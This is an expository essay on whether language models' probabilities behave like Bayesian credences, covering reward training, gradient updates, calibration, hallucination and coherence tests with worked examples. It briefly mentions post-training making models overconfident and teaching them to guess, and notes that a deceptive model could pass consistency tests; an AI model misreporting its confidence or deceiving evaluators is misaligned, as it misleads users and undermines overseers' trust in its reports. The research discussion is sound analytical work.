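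Suppose a pretrained model is asked about the curator's painting and answers "forgery" with probability 0.2 and "genuine" with probability 0.8. The reward is ln 3, about 1.10, for "forgery" and zero for "genuine". With b = 1, the two answers get weights of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the new probability of "forgery" is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, the same as the curator's credence after one positive pigment test. The objective is 0.34 at this new probability, compared with 0.22 if the model doesn't change and −0.51 if it always answers "forgery".

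If the developer sets b to 0.5, the factor for "forgery" becomes exp(2 ln 3) = 9, and its probability rises to 1.8/2.6 = 0.69. This matches the curator's credence after two independent positive tests, but there was no second test, and the raters' opinions haven't changed. With b = 2, the same reward gives a probability of only 0.30. The likelihoods fix the strength of the curator's evidence, whereas the corresponding factor in reward training depends on the scale of the reward and on the developer's choice of b.

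The "evidence" in this reading is the supposition that the model's output is optimal under the reward, which may have nothing to do with pigment. If raters prefer "forgery" because it makes a better story, its probability rises just as much.

Korbak and colleagues describe their proposal as preliminary. It doesn't explain, for example, why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula describes the model that training would produce at the optimum, so a developer who stops early may get a different one.

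The persona selection model applies the idea more broadly, treating post-training as evidence about which character the assistant is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) extends it to pretraining. During training, small transformers shifted between two Bayesian predictors, one that assumes every new task is one of the training tasks and one that allows for any task of the same general kind. The paper models training as a change in the posterior weights on these predictors, based on how well each fits the data and how complex it is.

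### Where real models depart from the theorems

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, objects that the result of Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. This is clearly right, because real documents don't come from a short list of hidden Markov models, and a real prompt may combine instructions, a pasted contract and half a conversation in a way that no source in the training data did. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give an idea of how much such a mismatch with the training data can matter. For a simplified transformer on regression tasks, they split the error into the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect Bayesian and the gap between the model and that Bayesian. Their bound on the gap shrinks with more training prompts but grows in proportion to the distance between the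 test inputs and the training inputs.

Genewein and colleagues concede that limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may keep a model from being Bayesian. They expect these problems to diminish, so that better models come closer to the ideal. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes a well-known experiment that complicates this expectation. Transformers were trained on sets of regression tasks, and each prompt contained examples of the task. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like a Bayesian who knows that every new task is one of their training tasks, and they couldn't solve new ones. Models trained on a large enough number of tasks could solve new ones because they departed from that Bayesian behavior, which was optimal for their training data.

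A defender can say that these models are still Bayesian, but with a broader prior that covers tasks outside their training data. Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift when they recovered the models' implied priors. This is a reasonable description, but it gives up part of the original claim, because in the mixture argument the training data fix the prior. If the prior can be broader than the data, something else about the network or its training, which the argument leaves unspecified, must help determine it.

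Language models' predictions also often change with the order of the examples, whereas a Bayesian who regards the observations as exchangeable must make the same prediction in any order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the important question is how much it increases log loss. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on coin flips, first mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. After 256 observations, log loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian's for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits higher for the 14-billion-parameter model. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially after few observations.

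That is impressive, but a sceptic can accept every number and still doubt that the network has a general method for weighing evidence. It could have learned something like (k + 1)/(n + 2), a rule of thumb that happens to be exactly Bayesian for coins. Harder tasks are a better test, and models do less well on them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) trained models to recommend flights, which required inferring hidden variables from a few observations. By the mixture argument, fine-tuning on the true answers should eventually produce Bayesian predictions. In practice it did not, although fine-tuning on the outputs of an explicit Bayesian model came close.

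Wu's main objection would apply even to a model that predicted perfectly. Conditioning redistributes probability among hypotheses the learner already has. It doesn't explain how the learner got those hypotheses, how it applies them to new cases, or what makes it believe one instead of merely supposing it. Wu illustrates part of this with two programs that must learn a hidden setting, either 0 or 1, from a single example. Both update correctly, have identical posteriors throughout, and report the right setting with probability 1. But one uses the setting to classify new cases, while the other classifies everything as if the setting were 0. Correct posteriors therefore can't show that a system acts on what it reports.

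Wu also denies, at least on the evidence so far, that gradient training is conditioning on a distribution over weights. An experiment by Genewein and colleagues shows one way training and conditioning differ. They pretrained networks on flips of coins with uniformly random biases, then set a new target in which half the coins had a bias of 0.2 and half 0.8. No sequence of flips can turn the uniform prior into a posterior with two peaks, so no prompt made of flips can prepare an ideal predictor for this mixture. Adjusting the weights could, so fine-tuning took a network to a state that it could never have reached by conditioning on flips.

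### One training step compared with one Bayesian update

A training step can differ from a Bayesian update even when both go in the right direction. Suppose a model predicts pigment reports that come from one of two sources. Source 1 writes "positive" 90% of the time and source 2 writes it 30% of the time. The model already has these rates right, and training can change only p, the probability of source 1. We can write p in terms of its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

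Let L1 and L2 be the probabilities that the two sources give to the report the model reads. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by L1/L2, so it adds ln(L1/L2) to z. Training instead follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, ln(p L1 + (1 − p) L2). Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

p(1 − p)(L1 − L2) / (p L1 + (1 − p) L2)

The posterior probability of source 1 is q = p L1 / (p L1 + (1 − p) L2), and the gradient equals q − p, the posterior minus the prior. An ordinary training step multiplies this difference by the learning rate, which the developer chooses, and adds the result to z.

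After the report "positive", L1 = 0.9 and L2 = 0.3.

| Prior p | Posterior q | Bayes adds to z | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.429 | 1.10 | 0.229 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | 0.002 |

For a Bayesian, the report is equally strong evidence in both cases. The gradient is more than a hundred times smaller in the second case, because a source to which the model assigns a low probability contributes little to its predictions, so changing that source's weight barely improves them. With a learning rate of 1, the model would need between four and five steps on the same report to triple the odds from a prior of 0.2, and about 335 steps from a prior of 0.001.

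Training also differs from Bayesian updating in how it treats repetition. A curator who reads a second copy of the same test report learns nothing new, because the copy was certain to agree with the original. In training, the second copy moves the model another step in the same direction. The gradient stays positive as long as p is below 1, so enough copies of one report would make the model almost certain of source 1.

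The result also depends on the learning rate and the order of the reports. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 for source 1, then reads one "positive" report and one "negative" report. Source 1 writes "negative" 10% of the time, and source 2 writes it 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.10 in either order. At a learning rate of 5, the model ends at 0.13 if the positive report comes first and 0.19 if it comes last. At a learning rate of 1, it ends at about 0.21 in either order, so the probability rises slightly when it should have halved.

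Some step rules would match Bayes exactly. One takes the gradient of p ln L1 + (1 − p) ln L2, the average of the two log-likelihoods, divides it by p(1 − p), and uses a learning rate of 1. The step is then ln(L1/L2) for any prior. Reward training at its optimum does the same if the reward is the log-likelihood and b = 1, which is why a reward of ln 3 reproduced the pigment test. Pretraining instead uses the log of the average likelihood. Dividing its gradient by p(1 − p) brings the steps for the two priors in the table much closer together, to 1.43 and 2.00, but neither equals the Bayesian step of 1.10.

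This example is only an illustration, since a language model has billions of weights and no single dial for each source, and its optimizer rescales the gradients in ways the example leaves out. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes a training step as a different kind of update. It approximates the network as linear around its current weights, puts a prior on the weights, and moves to the most probable weights given the data. The resulting step lies between an ordinary gradient step and a natural-gradient step, which rescales the gradient by how much each change would alter the model's predictions. A very loose prior gives the natural-gradient step, and a very tight one gives an ordinary step with a tiny learning rate. The paper calls this Bayesian model questionable. Even if we accept it, the prior is over weights, and it doesn't require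 the language model's odds on a forgery to triple when it trains on a positive test.

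## What training makes the probabilities track

Over many steps, training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, although a single step doesn't change the model's odds as Bayes' rule would. Whether the probabilities also match how often claims are true depends on what people wrote.

### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose 100 documents mention the year in which a certain bridge opened. Seventy say 1874, thirty say 1878, and nothing else in a document helps to predict which year it gives. If a model assigns a probability of p to 1874 and the rest to 1878, its average log loss on the year is

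L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611. It is higher if the model hedges (0.693 at p = 0.5) or exaggerates (0.765 at p = 0.9 and 1.389 at p = 0.99).

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the real frequency. Log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The average absolute difference is not proper. In the bridge example it equals 0.7 − 0.4p, where p is the probability the model gives to the majority's date. This is lowest at p = 1, so a model trained on it would become certain of that date.

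None of these calculations uses the year the bridge actually opened. If it opened in 1878, the best value of p is still 0.7, and the model gives a 70% probability to a mistake that most of the writers made.

Actual models behave roughly like this. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four models of up to 4 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on two conflicting answers to the same questions. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models also split almost evenly. Answers with no conflicting alternative averaged 0.60 to 0.66.

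### Whether the truth has any advantage

A true answer might still get a higher probability than its frequency suggests, because it fits with other things the model has learned, such as the rules of arithmetic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on a corpus in which each of 5,000 maths problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, every error in a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

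The usual test compares the right solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the right one is more probable. This overstates the preference for truth when an error can take many forms. Suppose there are 12 possible errors and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right solution 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The right solution wins every comparison, although the model puts as much probability on error as on truth. Krestnikov therefore counts all the possible errors together:

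share = P(right) / [P(right) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that simply matches the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairs won | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
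| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, which is 9 points above chance, while the pairwise test suggests an advantage of 37 points. The smaller models scored below 50%, but this doesn't mean they favored the errors, because they also put probability on solutions that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model put more than a third of the probability on wrong solutions, and the largest put 0.3% on them.

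An ideal predictor of this corpus would have scored 50%, so log loss doesn't explain the 9 points. They are a small calibration error in favour of the truth, and must come from the network or the way it learns. Krestnikov first suspected compression, since one short rule generates all the right answers while the model has to memorize random errors one by one. The experiments designed to show this failed: when the corpus used two false rules instead of one, the right solution won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, but its share stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a result.

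Against one consistent false rule, the right solution had no advantage at any model size. Models preferred it in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. With lengths matched, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Frequency had a large effect, with models preferring the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible error. The right solution did have an advantage over a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The largest model preferred the right solution in 55.6% of those pairs, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

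Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. The right solution scored 54–57% against random errors and about 50% against errors that followed a consistent rule. When a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that a model could learn to predict the error, the score fell to 43–45%. The right solution was still more probable than the particular error in the corpus, and Krestnikov can't say whether these models had moved towards the errors or just become less confident in the right answer.

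The experiments used tiny models and artificial corpora. In ordinary text, a false claim usually conflicts with other things people have written, so the truth may have a larger advantage. The share is hard to measure there, because nobody can list every false sentence a writer might have produced. But the experiments count against the idea that predicting text automatically favours what is true. A popular misconception is much more like the consistent rule than the random errors.

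### Why base models are calibrated anyway

If 70% of the documents that date a bridge say 1874, a model that gives 1874 a probability of 0.7 is calibrated about what documents say. It is also calibrated about bridges only if the majority is right about 70% of the time when documents split 70 to 30. If such majorities are right 95% of the time, the model is underconfident. It will be overconfident about popular misconceptions, because the majority of documents are wrong about them.

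Given this, base models do surprisingly well. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability that the larger models gave each letter was close to how often options given that probability were right. This held even for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the bridge example would lead one to expect worse results.

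Calibration depended on the format of the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the models chose that option too rarely. The models were also poor at judging whether their own answers were true, giving probabilities close to 50%, unless the prompt included worked examples of this task.

Lettered options make calibration easier because each answer is a single token. A model asked for the capital of France in its own words can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and log loss never scores the total probability of all the ways to say Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are often calibrated at the level of meaning too. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped those with the same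 meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where that group has 70% of the samples.

Training might produce calibration because a miscalibrated model can easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, counting every wording of it, on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering this probability to 0.6 whenever it is 0.7 would reduce the log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, would reduce its loss. They assume, but do not prove, that pretraining makes these easy improvements. This is plausible, and much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible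 predictor.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can also predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up giving each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The model writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less probable, it has to start with the first token, when "It's" or "The" could still lead to any city.

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained on rewards or preferences may not be, because that training doesn't minimize log loss. Models that reason step by step before answering may not be either, because they can't predict their answer before doing the reasoning.

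The researchers tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas calibration improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

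They also tested the condition about foresight more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a maths question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded but not where it failed, which was mostly in the cases with step-by-step reasoning. This is good support for the explanation, though it comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

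Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, report results that fit the prediction about reasoning less well. When post-trained models answered science and maths questions, often using more than a thousand tokens, agreement among ten samples remained a well-calibrated measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues said only that reasoning can break calibration, so this doesn't refute them. Different measures of calibration could also explain some of the difference. Müller and colleagues rely partly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if accuracy were 20 points above confidence at every level. But they also describe the calibration plots as well aligned, so the choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation, and the foresight condition may be stricter than it needs to be.

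### Invented facts and honest uncertainty

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model will state many falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which no rule can predict. Their argument uses an old statistical result that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of those in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model produces unfamiliar birthday statements at about the same rate. Nearly all of these are false, because each person has hundreds of possible wrong birthdays and the model can't tell which one is right.

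Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and d measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.2, N is 100 million and d is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense, because people state birthdays in the training text.

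A model that invents a birthday may be as uncertain as it could be, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. A program that samples from those probabilities still prints one date, in the same wording it would use for a well-known date such as Einstein's birthday. A single false answer from a base model is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. Measuring the model's confidence requires looking at the probabilities or drawing more samples.

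### How post-training changes calibration

Rewarding right answers can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 on each question in a set, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% right. If it always gives the more probable answer, it gets 70% right. A reward for correctness therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1, unless the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits the change. Kalai and colleagues add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores also teaches models to guess.

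Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted each model's probabilities into ten bins and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, added another 2.74 points of error. The increase in error varied a lot between models. From base model to assistant, the error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

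The same researchers found that moving an identical answer from the user's message to the assistant's own raised the assistants' confidence in it by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the readout. They attributed each of the four options to the assistant in turn, including the three wrong ones, and calibration got worse. This weakens the argument that the added confidence is a sensible response to evidence because a model's own answers may be more reliable than a stranger's.

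Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated percentages were less well calibrated after instruction tuning, whereas Terranova and colleagues had found that their calibration generally improved. The difference may be due to the test, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for every option, not just the model's preferred answer.

Some of the miscalibration is easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues found that their reward-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. The probabilities still carried information about which answers were doubtful, but their scale was wrong. Müller and colleagues think the problem is worse in many newer models, because instruction tuning puts nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question,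 and rescaling can't recover the lost differences between questions. Reasoning models vary by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which consider several options as they reason, kept their token probabilities spread out and were about as well calibrated as their base models or better. OpenAI's gpt-oss settled on one option early, and its token probabilities collapsed.

It isn't clear that rewards are the main cause of miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example conversations did better. That fits the theory, since training on examples uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that training on examples can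 also make models substantially overconfident. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only on the data it scores, and example conversations are very different from exam questions.

Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence with label smoothing, which takes a small part of the target probability from each correct token and spreads it equally over the whole vocabulary. This worked well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and less well for smaller ones. Calibration can improve this way without the model tracking the evidence any better. With only the two dates as options and 10% smoothing, the best probability for 1874 in the bridge example falls from 0.70 to 0.68, even though the documents are the same. Lowering the probability helps only if the model would otherwise have been overconfident.

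Most of this evidence comes from open models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the published reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI included some in its earlier report on GPT-4.

### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the questions are about geography, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 50% of the time. The model is then underconfident about geography and overconfident about medicine. A second model with the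 same answers reports 90% for geography and 50% for medicine. Both have a calibration error of zero on the full set, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21. Unlike calibration error, a proper score rewards a forecaster for telling easy questions from hard ones.

A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. Kadavath and colleagues used only trivia questions to train models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The larger models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia, but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, programming and story completion, usually by being too low. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can be calibrated on several sets at once if it can tell which set a question belongs to and predict its own answers.

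Calibration on many different question sets shows that a model's probabilities carry information about how likely its answers are to be right. Reading the probabilities as credences requires this. But calibration doesn't show that the confidence is the model's own, since a good predictor of many speakers could also be calibrated.

Calibration also doesn't show whether a particular probability is reasonable. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 paintings a 0.2 probability of being a forgery, and 200 of them are forgeries. The model is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if 100 of the paintings came from one dealer, and 90 of those are forgeries, the model is badly miscalibrated on the dealer's paintings. If the curator's painting is one of them, its 0.2 belongs to both a set on which the model is calibrated and a set on which it isn't.

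## Whether the probabilities fit together and guide choices

A model can be well calibrated and still give inconsistent probabilities. A bridge that opened in 1874 opened in the 1870s, so a model should be at least as confident of the decade as of the year. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration left these violations in place.

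Credences in related claims constrain one another and should guide action. If a model's probabilities are its opinions about a painting, its probability for "forgery" should be consistent with its probability for "genuine" and with its choice of whether to buy the painting. These requirements don't apply if the probabilities are only predictions of text.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the painting is a forgery and 0.5 that it is genuine. Someone who bets on both at these probabilities pays 1.10 for two tickets and gets back 1, because exactly one ticket wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when the set is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution assigns all of them.

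### Tests of the axioms

In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(rain) + P(cold without rain) − P(rain or cold)

Sums with more positive than negative terms were too high, as they are when people make the judgments. Larger models did better, but none was coherent.

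Zhu and Griffiths suggest that these answers could come from coherent probabilities. In their preferred account, a judge draws a few samples from an underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. With eight samples and a prior that counts as two more, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three terms above then give answers of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. The answers for a claim and its negation would still add up to 1.

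Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a more detailed test on Jev, a closed model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had one correct label out of three. In most items, the labels described whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per item which label applied. For Qwen, they read the probability of the first token, and for some questions they also asked it to state a probability.

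| Measure | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of a label plus its negation | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of that sum, minus 1 | 0 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 (of 480) | 0 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 (of 480) | 0 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

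Jev did best but was still incoherent. Its answers varied a little when the researchers repeated a question, but that variation alone would produce an average distance of only about 0.013. Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions, so at least some of its incoherence comes from how the researchers asked the questions. Li and colleagues tested only one language model, without step-by-step reasoning, and used one wording for each type of question.

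Jev's answers partly fit the idea of coherent probabilities pulled towards 0.5. They averaged 0.38 for a single label instead of 0.33, and the same pull would lower the average for "not this label" from 0.67 to 0.62. That average was 0.62 when the question named the other two labels, but 0.67 when it used the word "not". The pull would also keep answers between about 0.14 and 0.86, but many were more extreme.

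### Noise or no single credence

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against a model could guarantee. For the painting it is 0.05, because selling half of each ticket brings in 0.55 and costs 0.50. They asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return the next day. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

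Even GPT-OSS-120B's small incoherence was mostly not random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence grew when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and much more when the user reported a gut feeling of about 70%. It almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt. The model can apparently work out a coherent set of answers, but it doesn't seem to use one when it gets the questions separately. Filbry and co-authors likewise found coherence within one conversation but not across conversations.

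Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated unstable answers from lasting inconsistency in seven recent models. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the paper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if so, and 0.374 that it closes if not. By the law of total probability, the plant closes with probability

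0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Even if a model gets all of these numbers wrong, its direct answer should still equal the sum calculated from its other answers.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both missed by 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 points near 50%. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers should remove much of the error. Gemini's errors varied just as much, but many scattered around values other than zero. These offsets differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases.

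A noisy readout of one credence would produce scatter around a single value. A constant pull towards 0.5 is also a fault in the readout, which a researcher could estimate and correct. Gemini's lasting errors are more serious, but they concern the relation between different propositions. A model could have one definite credence in the plant closing and another in the newspaper being careful, yet combine them irrationally.

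If a model kept giving conflicting probabilities for the same proposition, that would count against its having a single credence in it. For example, a model might reliably give 0.3 when asked whether a painting is a forgery and 0.6 when asked whether it is not genuine. If the gap varied from painting to painting, and the model's choices followed whichever wording was used, neither number would be its credence.

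Jev shows a mild version of this. Its yes/no and multiple-choice answers about the same label differed by 0.091 on average, compared with 0.012 between repetitions of one question, and rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to 1 didn't help. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether choices changed with the wording. Smolin and Wilder's result is evidence against such dependence on wording, since a single number per case predicted capable models' responses to differently framed questions.

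### People are incoherent too

Those who think models have credences can reply that people are incoherent too, and nobody concludes from this that people have no degrees of confidence. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 people who had judged the chances of Trump and Biden in various states before the 2020 US election. The sum of the two candidates' probabilities in a state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated two results together as more likely than one of them alone in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%.

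The comparison probably favours GPT-5, which had access to its seven most recent answers. That was enough to cover all the questions about single states, so it could calculate Biden's chance in a state by subtracting Trump's from 100.

The reply is right that incoherence alone doesn't rule out credences, since these people have credences and were less coherent than GPT-5. But we attribute credences to people because their confidence also shows in what they do, and the reply provides no such evidence about models. Coherent answers don't provide that evidence either. Li and colleagues note that a program could answer 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its complement. It would pass all their yes/no checks without knowing anything about the items.

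### Whether stated probabilities account for choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between models' probabilities and their actions with four medical tasks. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same patient and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

If the probability a model states is the belief behind its choice, then among patients given the same probability, the choice should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses 40 of the patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules out the condition in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the rate of illness is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the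 choices must depend on information that the stated probability leaves out. This test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

Every model failed the test on every task, though by varying amounts. Using a model's choice as well as its stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The extra reasoning made little difference for GPT-5, and the gap between its two figures is smaller than the uncertainty around them.

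Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' choices shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly violated the requirement in only one, Llama on the fever task.

A model can have a single credence in each case and still fail the information test. If it has credences of 0.27 and 0.33 in two cases but reports both as 30%, its choices will still reflect the difference. Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

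The same study tested coherence with the law of iterated expectation. In this setting, the law is effectively the rule that Potash used, applied to facts the model hasn't yet seen about a patient. The language models typically violated it by much more than a statistical model that the researchers had trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently best, and those that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's probabilities can therefore be a fairly good guide to its choices even if they aren't coherent.

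Reasoning mattered more when the experimenters specified how bad each kind of error was. If missing a forgery is four times as bad as a false alarm, a curator should act whenever the probability of forgery is above 0.2. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used problems of this kind, with known correct probabilities, to separate losses due to wrong probabilities from losses due to choices that didn't fit the stated probabilities. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no losses of either kind. Without reasoning, its choices often didn't fit its probabilities. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, the model picked the action that followed from it only 87–90% of the time.

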